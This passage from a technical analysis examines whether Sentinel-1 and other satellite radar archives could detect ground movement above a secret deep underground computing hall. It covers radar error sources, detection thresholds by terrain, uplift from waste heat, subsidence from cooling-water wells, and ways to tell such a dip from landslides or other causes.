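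Other people later circulated measurements of ground movement at the site. The *GEOAI February 2026 Newsletter* calls several of these measurements questionable or unclear in their methods, and announces a separate analysis of Sentinel-1 images. Until analysts publish their image dates, coherence and reference points, outsiders cannot tell whose figures to trust. The bombs could have caused any movement measured between images taken before and after the strike, and the analysts already knew where the plant was.

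## The smallest movement the archives can show

Radar could measure the damage at Mount Mantap because the mountain moved by metres. Above a deep hall in strong rock, the ground may move by only a few millimetres in several years, which is about the size of the errors in a good radar time series. The weather usually causes the largest error. Other errors come from changes in the ground cover, wrong heights in the elevation model, and a slow drift caused by damp soil and growing plants.

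### The size of each error

Emardson, Simons and Webb (2003), in *Neutral atmospheric delay in interferometric synthetic aperture radar applications*, measured the effect of the weather with 126 GPS stations in southern California. GPS receivers record how much the air delays their signals. By comparing pairs of stations on pairs of dates, the researchers calculated the false movement that a radar satellite would have recorded between the two places. Its typical size grew with the square root of the distance between them:

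error in millimetres ≈ 2.5 × √(distance in kilometres)

This gives 8 millimetres at 10 kilometres and 25 millimetres at 100 kilometres. A height difference of 1 kilometre between the stations added about 5 millimetres. Delays more than a day apart were essentially unrelated, which is why averaging many images reduces their effect. Analysts can also subtract part of the delay using weather models. According to *InSAR Error Budget for Large Scale Deformation* (De Zan, Parizzi and colleagues, 2019), this leaves a delay of 0.5 to 3 centimetres, depending on the location.

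Loss of coherence adds a random error to the phase of each patch of ground. For a patch of n averaged pixels with coherence γ, the error is roughly √((1 − γ²) / 2nγ²) radians. With 20 pixels in Sentinel-1 data, this is 1.2 millimetres at a coherence of 0.5 and about 3.4 millimetres at 0.2. Neighbouring patches have different errors, so averaging over a whole dip reduces them. Averaging reduces the error from the weather much less, because neighbouring patches share it.

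A wrong height in the elevation model leaves some of the terrain's fringes in the interferogram. The false movement is

baseline × height error / (distance to the satellite × sin θ)

where θ is again the angle between the line of sight and the vertical. For Sentinel-1, a baseline of 100 metres and a height error of 10 metres give about 2 millimetres. The older European satellites ERS and Envisat looked down more steeply, at about 23 degrees, and their baselines were often longer. At 250 metres, the same height error gives 7 to 8 millimetres. A spoil heap newer than the elevation model has the same effect. Software can remove most of this error from a long series, because it rises and falls with the baseline and real sinking does not.

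The drift from soil and plants is harder to remove because it looks like steady movement. It builds up from small errors along a chain of short-interval pairs. Once the software has averaged neighbouring pixels, moisture and growing leaves affect short and long pairs differently, so two six-day pairs do not add up exactly to the 12-day pair that spans them.

Maghsoudi, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and correcting phase biases in short-term, multilooked interferograms*, used several methods to process 60 Sentinel-1 images of western Turkey taken within a year. The apparent speed of the ground depended heavily on the method.

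| Average apparent rate, mm a year | City | Forest | Cropland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-day pairs only | 7.1 | 15.0 | 40.2 |
| 6-, 12- and 18-day pairs | 5.0 | 8.8 | 21.1 |
| 6-day pairs, corrected | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12.8 |
| Phase linking | 4.7 | 4.2 | 11.0 |

Phase linking, which also uses long pairs, is almost unaffected by the bias. The six-day pairs exaggerated the movement of cropland by 29 millimetres a year compared with phase linking. Some of the remaining 11 millimetres a year may be real, since pumping groundwater lowers farmland in many parts of Turkey.

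The correction in the third row relies on the fact that, on average, a 12-day pair had 0.47 times the combined bias of the two six-day pairs that spanned the same period. The mismatch between the 12-day pair and the sum of the six-day pairs is therefore 0.53 times that combined bias, so dividing the mismatch by 0.53 recovers the combined bias. This works well on average, but at individual points the corrected rates still typically differed from those from phase linking by about 6 millimetres a year.

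Other studies found the same problem. *Systematic Interferometric Phase Biases and Their Impact on Earth Surface Deformation Monitoring* (2020) reports a bias of up to 6.5 millimetres a year from pairs of images taken a short time apart. Drique, Pinel-Puysségur and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracking subsidence in agricultural regions with InSAR* that error around Thessaloniki, Greece, built up faster over irrigated crops than over unirrigated ones. Over fruit trees, the error was mostly seasonal. Including pairs taken up to a year apart reduced the bias, but few fields in temperate regions stay coherent for that long.

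Averaging more images does not remove this bias. The bias also varies with ground cover, so an irrigated field among dry ones could look like a dip a few hundred metres wide.

### The error of a steady rate

To measure slow sinking, an analyst fits a straight line to the time series. The error of its slope depends on the error σ of each image, the number of images N and the length of the record T:

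rate error = σ√12 / (T√N)

The √12 appears because dates spread evenly over a period T have a standard deviation of T/√12, and a wider spread of dates fixes the slope more precisely. *Detection Threshold Estimates for InSAR Time Series* (Havazli and Wdowinski, 2021) gives a more exact version, σ/T × √(12(N − 1) / (N² + N)), which matters only when there are few images.

Suppose that each image has an error of 5 millimetres and that a satellite takes 90 images in three years, about one every 12 days. Then

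rate error = 5 × 3.46 / (3 × 9.49) ≈ 0.6 millimetres a year

Analysts commonly trust a movement only if it is at least twice its error. The smallest movement that meets this test is 1.2 millimetres a year, or 3.7 millimetres over the three years.

If the satellite keeps to the same schedule, doubling the length of the record divides the rate error by 2.8. This helps only if the ground keeps moving at the same rate. If the ground moves only during three years of digging, images from before and after are more useful. With 90 images on each side of the dig, the difference between the two average positions has an error of 5 × √(2/90), or 0.7 millimetres. A line fitted only to images taken during the dig gives the total movement with an error of 1.8 millimetres.

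All these figures assume that the errors in different images are independent, but some persist from one image to the next. The bias over vegetation accumulates, and a mistake in counting fringes can shift the measurement at every later date by 28 millimetres. Humidity varies with the seasons, buildings expand in summer, and clay swells when it is wet. These cycles largely cancel over several complete years but can distort a short or interrupted record.

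Havazli and Wdowinski simulated the weather error over a semi-arid part of New Mexico, using 100 series for each length of record. For images taken every six days, they give a detection threshold of about 4 millimetres a year for a three-year record and about 1 millimetre a year for records longer than five years. The first figure appears to be the full width of the range that contains 95 per cent of the errors, while the second appears to be half the width. If half the width were used for both, the three-year threshold would be about 2 millimetres a year. In the humid tropics, the thresholds would be about three times as high.

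The same place provides a real test, because molten rock 19 kilometres down lifts the ground there by 2 to 2.5 millimetres a year. GPS stations confirm that the uplift is continuous. ERS images spanning 15 years showed the uplift clearly, although there were only 33 of one part of the area and 38 of the other. Errors from the weather largely hid it in five years of Envisat data, which included 27 images from one direction and 22 from the other.

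### How radar compares with GPS

The most recent comparison, in *DefoEye*, covers 2020 to 2024. Radar measurements typically differed from those of satellite positioning stations by 4.3 to 11.9 millimetres on individual dates, depending on the station, so an error of 5 millimetres per image is near the low end of that range. The rates differed by 0.80 millimetres a year, in reasonable agreement with the 0.3 to 0.9 that the formula predicts for images every 12 days. But the difference rose to 2.45 millimetres a year when the researchers left out two processing steps, so analysts can get noticeably different rates from the same images.

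Staniewicz and colleagues tested OPERA's maps of North America against a looser standard. About two thirds of the rates had to agree with GPS to within 5 millimetres a year, using roughly four years of images or more. The maps met this standard at all eight sites with enough GPS stations. A second test measured false movement where the ground was nearly still. The maps passed at 10 of 11 sites and failed on Unimak Island in Alaska. These results support using the maps to find sinking of a centimetre a year, but they do not establish that the maps can show 1 millimetre.

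Measurements over long distances take more time to reach a given accuracy. In *InSAR Performance for Large-Scale Deformation Measurement*, Parizzi, Brcic and De Zan predicted the error of radar rates across Germany from the noise in image pairs taken a short time apart, then compared the radar rates with those from positioning stations. The differences were only 3 per cent larger than predicted. In one example, reaching an accuracy of 1 millimetre a year took four years with corrections from a weather model and almost eight without them.

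### Why a narrow dip is easier to detect

Much of the weather's effect cancels between a narrow dip and the undisturbed ground beside it. If the nearest undisturbed ground is 10 kilometres away, the relationship that Emardson and colleagues found gives an error of 8 millimetres. The relationship applies only down to about that distance, but extending it to 1 kilometre gives a rough estimate of 2.5 millimetres. Theories of turbulence predict an even steeper fall over shorter distances. According to De Zan and colleagues, accuracies of 1 millimetre a year or better are typical only over short distances.

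Much of the weather error varies smoothly over several kilometres, so an analyst can also remove much of it by smoothing the map over that distance and subtracting the result from the original. This leaves a narrow dip almost intact, but would largely remove a dip several kilometres wide.

Weather models help less in measuring narrow dips. The model Parizzi and colleagues used has a 30-kilometre grid, too coarse to represent small patches of damp air. Over distances of up to 10 kilometres, its corrections made no difference at some sites and at best cut the variance of the error by slightly more than half. They helped mainly where the ground varied in height, because the model describes how the delay changes with altitude.

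Narrow dips also contain fewer measurement points. On OPERA's 30-metre grid, a circle 300 metres across has about 80 points, which is enough to average out much of the noise from low coherence over bare ground. If woodland leaves only five usable, one bad point can change the result.

### The satellite archives

| Satellite | Years | Wavelength | Repeat interval | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERS-1 and ERS-2 | 1991–2011 | 5.7 cm | Usually 35 days | Free |
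| Envisat | 2002–2012 | 5.6 cm | Usually 35 days | Free |
| ALOS | 2006–2011 | 24 cm | 46 days | Free |
| ALOS-2 | Since 2014 | 24 cm | 14 days | Partly free |
| TerraSAR-X | Since 2007 | 3.1 cm | 11 days | Commercial, with access for research |
| Sentinel-1 | Since 2014 | 5.5 cm | 6 or 12 days | Free |
| NISAR | Since 2025 | 24 cm | 12 days | Free |

The repeat interval is the shortest time between comparable images, and the actual gaps are often longer. ERS-2 lost most of its gyroscopes by early 2001, and many of its later images are useless for interferometry. Envisat failed in April 2012, and Sentinel-1 did not begin routine imaging until October 2014. For the two and a half years in between, the archives contain little except images ordered from commercial satellites.

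Sentinel-1B failed in December 2021, leaving the Sentinel-1 mission with one satellite until a replacement launched in December 2024. During those three years, Europe had an image every 12 days instead of every six, and some other regions lost much of their coverage. Halving the number of images raises the rate error by about 40 per cent.

Europe had the densest coverage from the start. Elsewhere, the European Space Agency gives priority to earthquake zones and volcanoes, and many other places have images from only one direction or at longer intervals. For example, most of the images Zhou and colleagues used over the Chinese coal panel were 24 days apart. At that interval, a three-year record has about 45 images, and the rate error in the worked example rises from 0.6 to almost 0.9 millimetres a year.

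NISAR has imaged nearly all land since August 2025 and should make coverage more even, but its public record is still very short. According to Alaska Satellite Facility's *Available NISAR Data*, fully validated images became available on 6 November 2026 and go back only to 21 October, which gives about four images per track by early December. Provisional versions go back to 17 June, and an uncalibrated sample covers parts of the period from October 2025 to January 2026. Analysts have to be careful when combining these sets, because changes in the processing software can create differences between them.

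In July, the facility announced in *NISAR L-Band Data Now Publicly Available* (2026) that it expected to release the full record by the end of 2026. It now plans to reprocess the older images in 2027. Even with those images, no place will have a three-year NISAR series before August 2028. L-band data also need an extra correction, because charged particles in the upper atmosphere delay NISAR's long-wavelength pulses far more than Sentinel-1's.

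### Maps that public services already provide

Analysts studying sites in Europe can start with finished maps. The European Ground Motion Service processes Sentinel-1 images of most of the continent at their full resolution of 20 by 5 metres, and its first release covered 2015 to 2020, according to *European Ground Motion Service Validation*. The service publishes line-of-sight maps, the same maps calibrated with satellite positioning stations, and a gridded version that separates vertical from east-west movement. Each grid cell has a complete time series, an average rate and an estimate of the seasonal cycle, according to *A multimodal Transformer for InSAR-based ground deformation forecasting with cross-site generalization* (2025).

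The gridded maps are convenient for a first look, but their cells are 100 metres wide and only a few fall inside a narrow dip, so the full-resolution maps are better for closer examination. Later releases each cover five years, and the European Environment Agency's *European Ground Motion Service* lists the maps for 2019 to 2023 as superseded. An analyst studying digging from 2016 therefore has to use the first release or reprocess the original images.

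OPERA covers the United States, Canada within 200 kilometres of the US border, and the mainland countries from Mexico to Panama. The European service updates its maps once a year, whereas OPERA's software can add a new image within hours. In the Philippines, the European-funded programme CopPhil has developed a national service that maps vertical and east-west movement.

Most of Asia, Africa and South America has no comparable public service. An analyst can instead download the Sentinel-1 images and process them with free software, including the programs behind OPERA, but this takes computing power and skill, and someone has to choose the place first. A country's own maps might also leave out sensitive sites, and an analyst would then need the original images.

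### When the first image comes too late

Interferometry measures ground movement since the first image in the series. The method treats the ground as undeformed on that date, as Kuai, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic framework for infrastructure deformation anomaly warning using InSAR observations*. If a crew had already been digging for two years by then, later images cannot show how far the ground sank during those years.

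Joining the Envisat and Sentinel-1 archives does not fill the gap between them. The satellites had different orbits and slightly different wavelengths, so an Envisat image from 2011 and a Sentinel-1 image from 2015 do not form a usable pair. An analyst can compare the rate of sinking in the two periods but cannot measure the movement between them. If a crew dug a hall between 2012 and 2014 and the ground then stopped moving, the free archives could show no movement before or after.

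An archive that starts after digging began also has no record of how the ground moved beforehand. At the Gotthard Base Tunnel, ERS images from before the digging made the later sinking much easier to interpret. Without such a record, an analyst may be unable to tell a new movement from one that began decades earlier.

A radar archive that starts after digging began can still show some of the movement, because draining groundwater can lower the surface for years, as it did at Vaðlaheiði in Iceland. Old levelling surveys may also record the original height of a road or railway, but a remote hillside may have no survey accurate to a few millimetres.

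### Limits by terrain

Bare desert rock offers the best conditions, because it has almost no plants to create a bias and usually lies under dry air. Cities are nearly as good. They have many persistent scatterers, which the bias hardly affects because the persistent-scatterer method does not average neighbouring pixels. But city ground also moves for many other reasons, so small movements there are harder to interpret.

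In snowy mountains, the main problem is the shortage of usable images. After leaving out the winters, Staniewicz and colleagues had only 44 images of a site in mainland Alaska from just over six years. Mathey, Doin and colleagues still mapped the slow rise of the mountains across an area of 350 by 175 kilometres with four years of Sentinel-1 data in *Spatial Heterogeneity of Uplift Pattern in the Western European Alps* (2022). Such a broad pattern has far more points to average than a narrow dip.

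The smallest movement that radar can detect in forests varies greatly. At the Three Sisters volcanoes in Oregon, among conifers and winter snow, Staniewicz and colleagues measured uplift of about 3 millimetres a year, which matched data from a GPS station. They had seven years of radar data, knew where to look, and were measuring a wide area raised by magma about 6 kilometres down. In denser forest, Sentinel-1 may provide no usable points. NISAR should do better there once it has a long enough record.

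The table gives rough limits for Sentinel-1, assuming a dip a few hundred metres wide that sinks steadily for three years. The errors per image are assumed round numbers, and the limit from noise is twice the rate error. The last column adds the bias that Maghsoudi and colleagues found with uncorrected 6-, 12- and 18-day pairs, compared with phase linking. Plants in desert and mountains are assumed to be too sparse to matter. These limits apply to one place that an analyst already suspects. A search of a whole region would need higher limits to avoid many false alarms.

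| Terrain | Error per image | Images in three years | Limit from noise alone | Limit with uncorrected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare desert rock | 4 mm | 90 | 1 mm a year | 1 mm a year |
| City | 5 mm | 90 | 1.2 mm a year | 1.5 mm a year |
| Snow-covered mountains | 8 mm | 21 | 4 mm a year | 4 mm a year |
| Forest with some usable points | 15 mm | 90 | 4 mm a year | 8 mm a year |
| Cropland | 10 mm | 90 | 2.4 mm a year | 12 mm a year |

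## Heat and water use once a hall is running

The example hall takes three years to dig but could run for decades, so even slow movement from its operation would have time to build up. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which comes to 150 megawatts at the example hall. If some of that heat warms the rock, the rock expands and the surface rises. If the operators carry the heat away with water pumped from wells, the surface may sink.

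### How little of the heat stays in the rock

Over five years, or 158 million seconds, the hall gives off

150 million watts × 158 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁶ joules

Warming a cubic metre of granite by one degree takes about 2.3 million joules. The hall's output would warm 100 million cubic metres of rock, 200 times the volume excavated, by about 100 degrees. Rock conducts heat far too slowly to absorb that much, so the operators have to use water or air to carry nearly all of the heat out of the hall.

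A small part still leaks into the rock. Suppose that the floors and roofs of the caverns, which have a combined area of 100,000 square metres, stay 10 degrees warmer than the rock was before. The leak is fastest at the start and slows as the nearby rock warms up. Its average over a time t is

average leak = 2 × k × temperature difference × area / √(πκt)

Here k is the conductivity of the rock, about 3 watts per metre per degree. The diffusivity κ, which sets how quickly heat spreads, is k divided by the heat capacity per cubic metre, or 1.3 millionths of a square metre per second. Over five years, heat leaks into the rock at an average of 0.24 megawatts, about 0.16 per cent of the hall's output. Most of that heat stays within 30 metres of the caverns.

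The rate at which heat leaks into the rock is proportional to the temperature difference between the rock and the hall's floors and roofs. For even 1 per cent of the heat output to enter the rock, the floors and roofs would have to be more than 60 degrees warmer than the rock, which would make the hall far too hot to work in.

### How far the surface would rise

The Mogi formula gives the uplift if the growth in the volume of the warm rock is known. A block that is free to expand grows by three times its coefficient of linear expansion, α, for each degree. Rock underground is not free, because the cooler rock around it holds it back. It grows by only α(1 + ν)/(1 − ν), which is 1.67α at the Poisson's ratio assumed for the example hall. The same factor appears in *ResFrac Technical Writeup* (2018), the manual for a program that simulates fluids and heat in fractured rock. Putting it into the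 Mogi formula gives

uplift = (1 + ν) α Q / (π ρc d²)

where Q is the heat stored in the rock, ρc is the heat capacity per cubic metre and d is the depth. The stiffness of the rock cancels out, so softer rock would not rise further.

The heat leaking into the rock totals 3.7 × 10¹³ joules over five years, enough to warm 1.6 million cubic metres of rock by 10 degrees. With a coefficient of linear thermal expansion of 8 millionths per degree, a typical value for granite, the surface 200 metres above the hall rises by 1.3 millimetres.

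At a depth of 50 metres, the same formula gives 21 millimetres, but this is wrong. The formula treats the warm rock as a point, and the site is about 320 metres across. For a warm layer much wider than it is deep, adding up many such points gives

uplift = 2(1 + ν) α × temperature rise × thickness

*Analytical Modeling of Thermal Shield-Induced Tilt Noise in Lunar Regolith* (2026), a paper on lunar instruments, derives the same result for ground warmed by sunlight. If the heat leaking from the hall were spread over the whole site, it would warm a layer of ground 16 metres thick by 10 degrees, so the uplift could not exceed 3.2 millimetres, however shallow the hall was.

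The actual site is intermediate in extent between a point and an endless layer. If it is treated as a disc with a radius R of 178 metres at depth d, the surface above its centre rises by a fraction 1 − d/√(R² + d²) of the rise for an endless layer. This fraction is 25 per cent at a depth of 200 metres and 73 per cent at 50 metres.

The leak could also be larger than 0.24 megawatts, because heat enters the pillars through the cavern walls and spreads into the rock above and below them. The last column of the table gives an upper limit, calculated as if the whole site, pillars included, were 10 degrees warmer than the surrounding rock.

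| Depth of the hall | Point formula | Disc, heat from floors and roofs | Disc, whole site warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1.3 mm | 0.8 mm | 1.9 mm |
| 50 m | 21 mm (not valid) | 2.4 mm | 5.5 mm |

These are totals after five years, so the deeper hall would raise the surface by at most 0.4 millimetres a year on average, which is too little for Sentinel-1 to measure even over bare desert. The shallower hall would raise it at a rate close to the limit of what Sentinel-1 can measure there. In fractured rock the uplift might be smaller, since part of the expansion would close open cracks.

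The stored heat grows with the square root of time, so almost half of the five-year uplift comes in the first year, and the uplift takes 20 years to reach twice its five-year value. In the first year, the rock above may still be sinking as it drains, and a few tenths of a millimetre of uplift would only make the sinking look slightly slower.

### Heat under Chicago

Cities have been warming the ground beneath them for much longer. Rotta Loria (2023), in *The silent impact of underground climate change on civil infrastructure*, studied the Loop, the dense central district of Chicago, where basements, car parks and railway tunnels leak heat. Sensors in these spaces have recorded temperatures since 2019. Rotta Loria used the readings in a three-dimensional computer model of the district that covers 1951 to 2051.

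The ground under the Loop started at 11.2 degrees Celsius. In the model it has since warmed by 1 to 5 degrees on average, depending on the soil layer, and by more than 15 degrees in some spots. The basements and tunnels leak up to almost 10 watts of heat per square metre, but the average is usually below 1. The example hall's 2.4 watts per square metre falls within this range. The Loop leaks about 8 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 0.9 megawatts, which is only about four times as much heat as the hall would put into the ground.

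Average vertical movements in the model stay within about 1 millimetre. Close to the heat sources, the ground rises by more than 12 millimetres in some places and sinks by more than 8 millimetres in others. It rises where harder clay, sand and rock expand as they warm, and sinks where heat permanently shrinks soft clay that has never carried a load heavier than its present one.

The model's temperatures match recent measurements, but its ground movements are calculated. The largest movements occur in the soil next to warm walls and floors, not necessarily at street level, where a satellite could measure them. Most of the Loop's heat sources lie less than 20 metres down, and they have been warming the ground for 70 years.

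How much the surface rises also depends on the type of rock. For the limestone beneath Chicago, Rotta Loria uses an expansion coefficient of 2.2 millionths per degree, about a quarter of the value assumed above for granite, so a hall in that limestone would raise the surface by about a quarter as much.

### Heat from nuclear waste

Repositories for spent nuclear fuel are a closer match to a deep hall in hard rock, but all their heat has to pass into the rock. Rutqvist and Tsang (2024) describe the Swedish and Finnish design in *Modeling nuclear waste disposal in crystalline rocks*. Copper canisters of hot waste stand in holes in the floors of tunnels about 500 metres down. Workers pack clay around the canisters and fill the tunnels.

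Probert and Claesson (1997), in *Thermoelastic stress due to a rectangular heat source in a semi-infinite medium*, derived a full solution for the Swedish design, including the movement of the surrounding rock. At Forsmark, the Swedish site, the tunnels are 40 metres apart and the canisters at least 6 metres apart, which allows 240 square metres for each canister. A repository with 4,000 canisters would cover about 1 square kilometre. If it warmed 300 metres of rock by an average of 20 degrees, the simpler disc formula gives a rough estimate of 4 centimetres for the rise of the surface. Both the thickness and the temperature are assumed round figures.

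SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's nuclear waste, calculated that heat from the waste would barely have reached the surface after 1,000 years. Since hardly any of it escapes before then, the rock keeps storing more heat and the surface keeps rising for centuries. Rutqvist and Tsang expect the heat to stress the rock around the tunnels most at a much earlier stage, 50 to 100 years after workers emplace the waste. A rise of four centimetres over several centuries is a small fraction of a millimetre a year, so a radar archive a few decades long would hardly show it.

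Because heat spreads slowly through rock, the ground around a hall would stay warm after the hall closed. If the operators switched off the computers and sealed the caverns, most of the uplift would last for a century or more.

### A geothermal field measured by radar

Radar has recorded ground movement caused by temperature changes where people force water through the rock. The flowing water moves heat much faster than conduction does. At the Blue Mountain geothermal plant in Nevada, wells bring up hot water from a depth of about 1,200 metres. Other wells return the cooled water at an average depth of 1,700 metres, and the rock shrinks as it cools.

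Koirala, Kwiatek and colleagues (2024), in *Induced seismicity and surface deformation associated with long-term and abrupt geothermal operations*, measured ground movement with 145 ascending and 142 descending Sentinel-1 images taken from 2014 to 2021. The ground sank by up to 10 millimetres a year, and by 4.8 centimetres in total, sinking most above the wells.

Koirala and colleagues then compared three possible causes. Rock shrinking as it cooled reproduced the measurements on its own with a typical error of 3.9 millimetres, and slow slip on a fault alone did so with an error of 4.8 millimetres. Falling water pressure alone did no better than assuming that the ground had not moved. In the best fit, which combined all three, fault slip accounted for 63 per cent of the sinking, cooling for 36 per cent and pressure for less than 1 per cent.

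The split between slip and cooling is uncertain because slip alone and cooling alone fit almost equally well. The model also assumes that the rock shrinks freely, which gives 1.8 times as much movement per degree of cooling as the formula used here. This assumption should affect the estimated temperature change more than the estimated share of the sinking due to cooling.

Feigl and Batzli found no measurable ground movement in radar images of the area immediately around FORGE, an experimental geothermal site in Utah.

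### Wells for cooling water

Groundwater makes a good coolant because it stays cool all summer. But pumping it compresses the ground, as drainage into a tunnel does.

The amount of water the hall needs depends on how it is cooled. If water passes through once and warms by 10 degrees, the hall needs 3.6 tonnes a second, or about 113 million tonnes a year. Evaporating water in cooling towers removes far more heat per tonne, so the hall would need only roughly 60 litres a second, or about 2 million tonnes a year.

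Shanghai's factories pumped groundwater on the larger of these scales. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2020) report in *Integrated management of groundwater exploitation and recharge in Shanghai* that the city pumped 87.5 million tonnes of water from 708 deep wells in 1949, less than the example hall would need without evaporation. Pumping peaked at about 200 million tonnes in 1963. Shi and Bao write in *Case History No. 9.2. Shanghai, China* that the city used the water mainly for cooling.

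Shanghai stands on about 300 metres of sand and clay. Survey marks in the city sank by 98 millimetres a year between 1956 and 1959, and one had dropped 2.63 metres by 1965. An area of 121 square kilometres sank by more than half a metre. The city began to restrict pumping in 1963. Some factories switched to river water, and others installed refrigeration equipment that replaced the cooling from 200 wells. From 1965, textile mills also put cold water into the ground each winter and pumped it out in summer. In 1966 the urban area rose by only 6.3 millimetres.

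Shanghai is an extreme case, with hundreds of wells in very soft ground. A single industrial user can also move the surface, as radar showed at Montemurlo in Tuscany. In 2016, Tuscany's regional government began checking new Sentinel-1 images every 12 days, and software flagged any point whose speed changed by more than 10 millimetres a year within 150 days. In the summer of 2017, it flagged an industrial district in Montemurlo that had been almost still since 2014.

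Medici, Del Soldato and colleagues (2024), in *InSAR data for detection and modelling of overexploitation-induced subsidence*, traced subsidence to a laundry's wells. The ground was sinking by up to 50 millimetres a year, and by more than 10 millimetres a year across 0.4 square kilometres, four times the area of the example hall's site. Levelling confirmed the radar measurements. A borehole instrument measured compression at depths of about 38 and 86 metres, and a Mogi model of the radar data put the source at 88 metres.

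The ground partly rebounded between January and March 2018, and the same cycle recurred more weakly at about the same time of year in 2018 and 2019. Over several years, however, the ground continued to sink. Pumping can therefore cause both seasonal and lasting movement at the same place.

From 2019 to 2021, the laundry took about 25,000 cubic metres of water a year. Evaporative cooling at the example hall would take about 80 times as much. Medici and colleagues had no pumping records from 2017, so they could not confirm what had started the sinking. A well in different ground might also have much less effect. But in soft sediment, wells for the hall could easily move the surface more than its heat or excavation would.

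Hard rock compresses less than soft ground, but it also tends to hold less water. The wettest stretch of the Gotthard road tunnel now lets in 8 litres a second, far less than the 60 that evaporative cooling would need. The operators of a hall in a mountain might have to put their wells in the nearest valley, where the ground is softer. Any dip in the surface would then form around the wells, perhaps kilometres from the hall.

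### Putting the water back

Operators can keep the water pressure up by returning the used water to the ground, but this also puts the heat into the ground. If they returned all the water, 10 degrees warmer, to a water-bearing layer 50 metres thick, it would warm about 4 more square kilometres of the layer by 10 degrees each year. The formula for a wide layer, with the same constants as for granite, gives an uplift of about 1 centimetre over the warmed area. This is several times the uplift from the heat that leaks out of the caverns, and radar could measure it in many places.

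Cooling the layer again each winter, as Shanghai's textile mills did, would turn the steady rise into a seasonal one, but the operators would have to get rid of a year's heat in a few cold months. Operators of a hall beside the sea, a deep lake or a large river can avoid the problem by using that water for cooling and returning it, instead of using groundwater.

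## Telling a hidden hall from other causes of movement

A dip in a radar map does not show what caused it, and ground movement is common. Festa, Bonano and colleagues (2022), in *Nation-wide mapping and classification of ground deformation phenomena*, searched Sentinel-1 maps of Italy from March 2015 to December 2018 for clusters of at least three neighbouring points moving faster than 1 centimetre a year. They found 14,638 such clusters and attributed 31 per cent to landslides, 27 per cent to subsidence and 22 per cent to volcanic activity.

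*Open-source InSAR data for the characterization of geomorphic processes at different scales* (Becattini, Poggi and colleagues, 2025) found only 2,475 clusters at the same threshold, using European Ground Motion Service maps for 2019 to 2023. Part of the difference probably comes from the method, because Festa and colleagues included clusters from both viewing directions and used a finer grid. Their study period also included the central Italian earthquakes of 2016 and 2017. Lowering the threshold to 5 millimetres a year raised Becattini and colleagues' count to 9,818 clusters, covering 7,335 square kilometres, or about 2.4 per cent of Italy.

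Even that threshold is high for a buried hall. The highest estimate, which assumes full drainage of fractured rock, is that the ground above the example hall sinks by 26 millimetres, or about 5 millimetres a year averaged over a five-year map. In strong, dry rock the ground sinks by less than 2 millimetres in total, and neither survey would include the hall. A threshold low enough to include it would also add many more clusters with other causes.

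### Shape, direction and timing

| Cause | Usual shape | Usual timing | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | Broad bowl | Seasonal cycle, often with lasting sinking | Pumping rates, water levels |
| Longwall coal mine | Deep oval bowl that follows the face | Most of the sinking within weeks | Mining licences |
| Landslide | Patch moving downhill | Faster after rain or snowmelt | Landslide inventories, scars on the slope |
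| Settling fill | Confined to the filled area | Fastest at first, then slower for years | Old maps and photographs |
| Road or hydropower tunnel | Band along the route, or a cone over a wet fault | Follows the digging, sometimes with a delay | Public works records |
| Buried hall | Rounded dip, or a longer one if a fault drains | Follows the digging, sometimes with a delay | None, if the hall is secret |

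The direction of movement helps to distinguish a dip over a cavity from a landslide. The University of South Florida gives the Mogi formula for both horizontal and vertical movement, and the ratio of horizontal to vertical is x/d, the distance from the centre divided by the depth of the cavity. Ground directly above the cavity moves straight down. At a distance equal to the depth, the ground moves inwards as far as it sinks. The east side of the dip therefore shifts west and the west side shifts east, whereas a landslide carries the whole patch downhill.

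Becattini and colleagues divided the vertical speed of each cluster by its horizontal speed. The ratio was typically 0.3 to 1 for active landslides, while most subsidence clusters reached 15, the highest value on their plots. The horizontal speed covers only east-west movement, so a landslide moving north or south can look more like subsidence.

The ground was also steeper for landslides, with a median slope of about 15 degrees, compared with well below 5 for subsidence. But the researchers' procedure uses slope to sort the clusters, which accounts for some of this difference. It might also classify a dip over a hall inside a mountain as a landslide because the ground there is steep.

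Timing can rule out some causes. The landslide under the village of Castagnola, in Liguria, speeds up slightly in late winter and spring, and it slowed during a dry spell in 2023. Ground above an excavation should start to move after the digging begins, whatever the weather, though drainage can make this timing less clear, as it did in Seattle.

Software can look for the date on which a movement changed. Kuai and colleagues tested one such algorithm on three quay walls in Amsterdam. It searches for abrupt increases in the probability that a wall has moved too far, and it gave warnings for the two walls that collapsed and none for the third. The test was small, and the researchers knew the outline of each wall. An analyst looking for a hidden hall would not know its outline, and the ground over a hall might never move abruptly.

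A dip in the ground is better evidence of a hidden hall in strong rock than in soft sediment, although strong rock moves least. In soft sediment, wells, new buildings or natural compaction could each explain a dip of 2 centimetres. Few of these causes apply on a bare granite ridge far from any mine. The main alternatives to a hidden hall there are a known tunnel that drains the rock and the slow creep of a whole mountainside.

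### Estimating depth from the width of a dip

A deeper opening makes a wider dip. In the Mogi model, the sinking at a distance x from the centre is

sinking = sinking at the centre / (1 + x²/d²)^(3/2)

This falls to half its central value at x = 0.77d. Call that distance the half-width. Turned round, the formula gives

depth ≈ 1.3 × half-width

This result does not depend on the size of the cavity or the stiffness of the rock, but the shape of the opening matters. A small flat opening whose roof and floor move towards each other makes a narrower dip than a sphere at the same depth, and so does a long tunnel in clay, according to the trough formula. An analyst who measured a half-width of 150 metres would get a different depth from each model.

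| Assumed source | Half-width divided by depth | Depth for a half-width of 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| Small sphere | 0.77 | 195 m |
| Small flat opening | 0.57 | 265 m |
| Long tunnel in clay | 0.59 | 255 m |

The example hall is too wide for any of these models. If its caverns close evenly, and ignoring the lift from the removed weight, the dip has a half-width of about 185 metres, from which the formula for a sphere would put the hall about 240 metres down instead of 200. That estimate would be useful, but the analyst could not measure the half-width reliably in strong, dry rock, where the dip is only 1.9 millimetres deep at its centre. The analyst would have to trace where the ground has sunk by 1 millimetre, and the error at a single point is almost that large, even with three years of images from before the digging and three from after.

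Drainage makes the dip deeper and easier to measure, but the dip's width no longer gives the depth of the opening. At the repair shaft in Seattle, for example, Wnuk and colleagues report an initial dip covering 0.4 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 360 metres. If the dip was a cone, its half-width was 180 metres, and the Mogi formula would put the source at a depth of about 230 metres. But the shaft was only 37 metres deep, and its deepest wells reached 61 metres.

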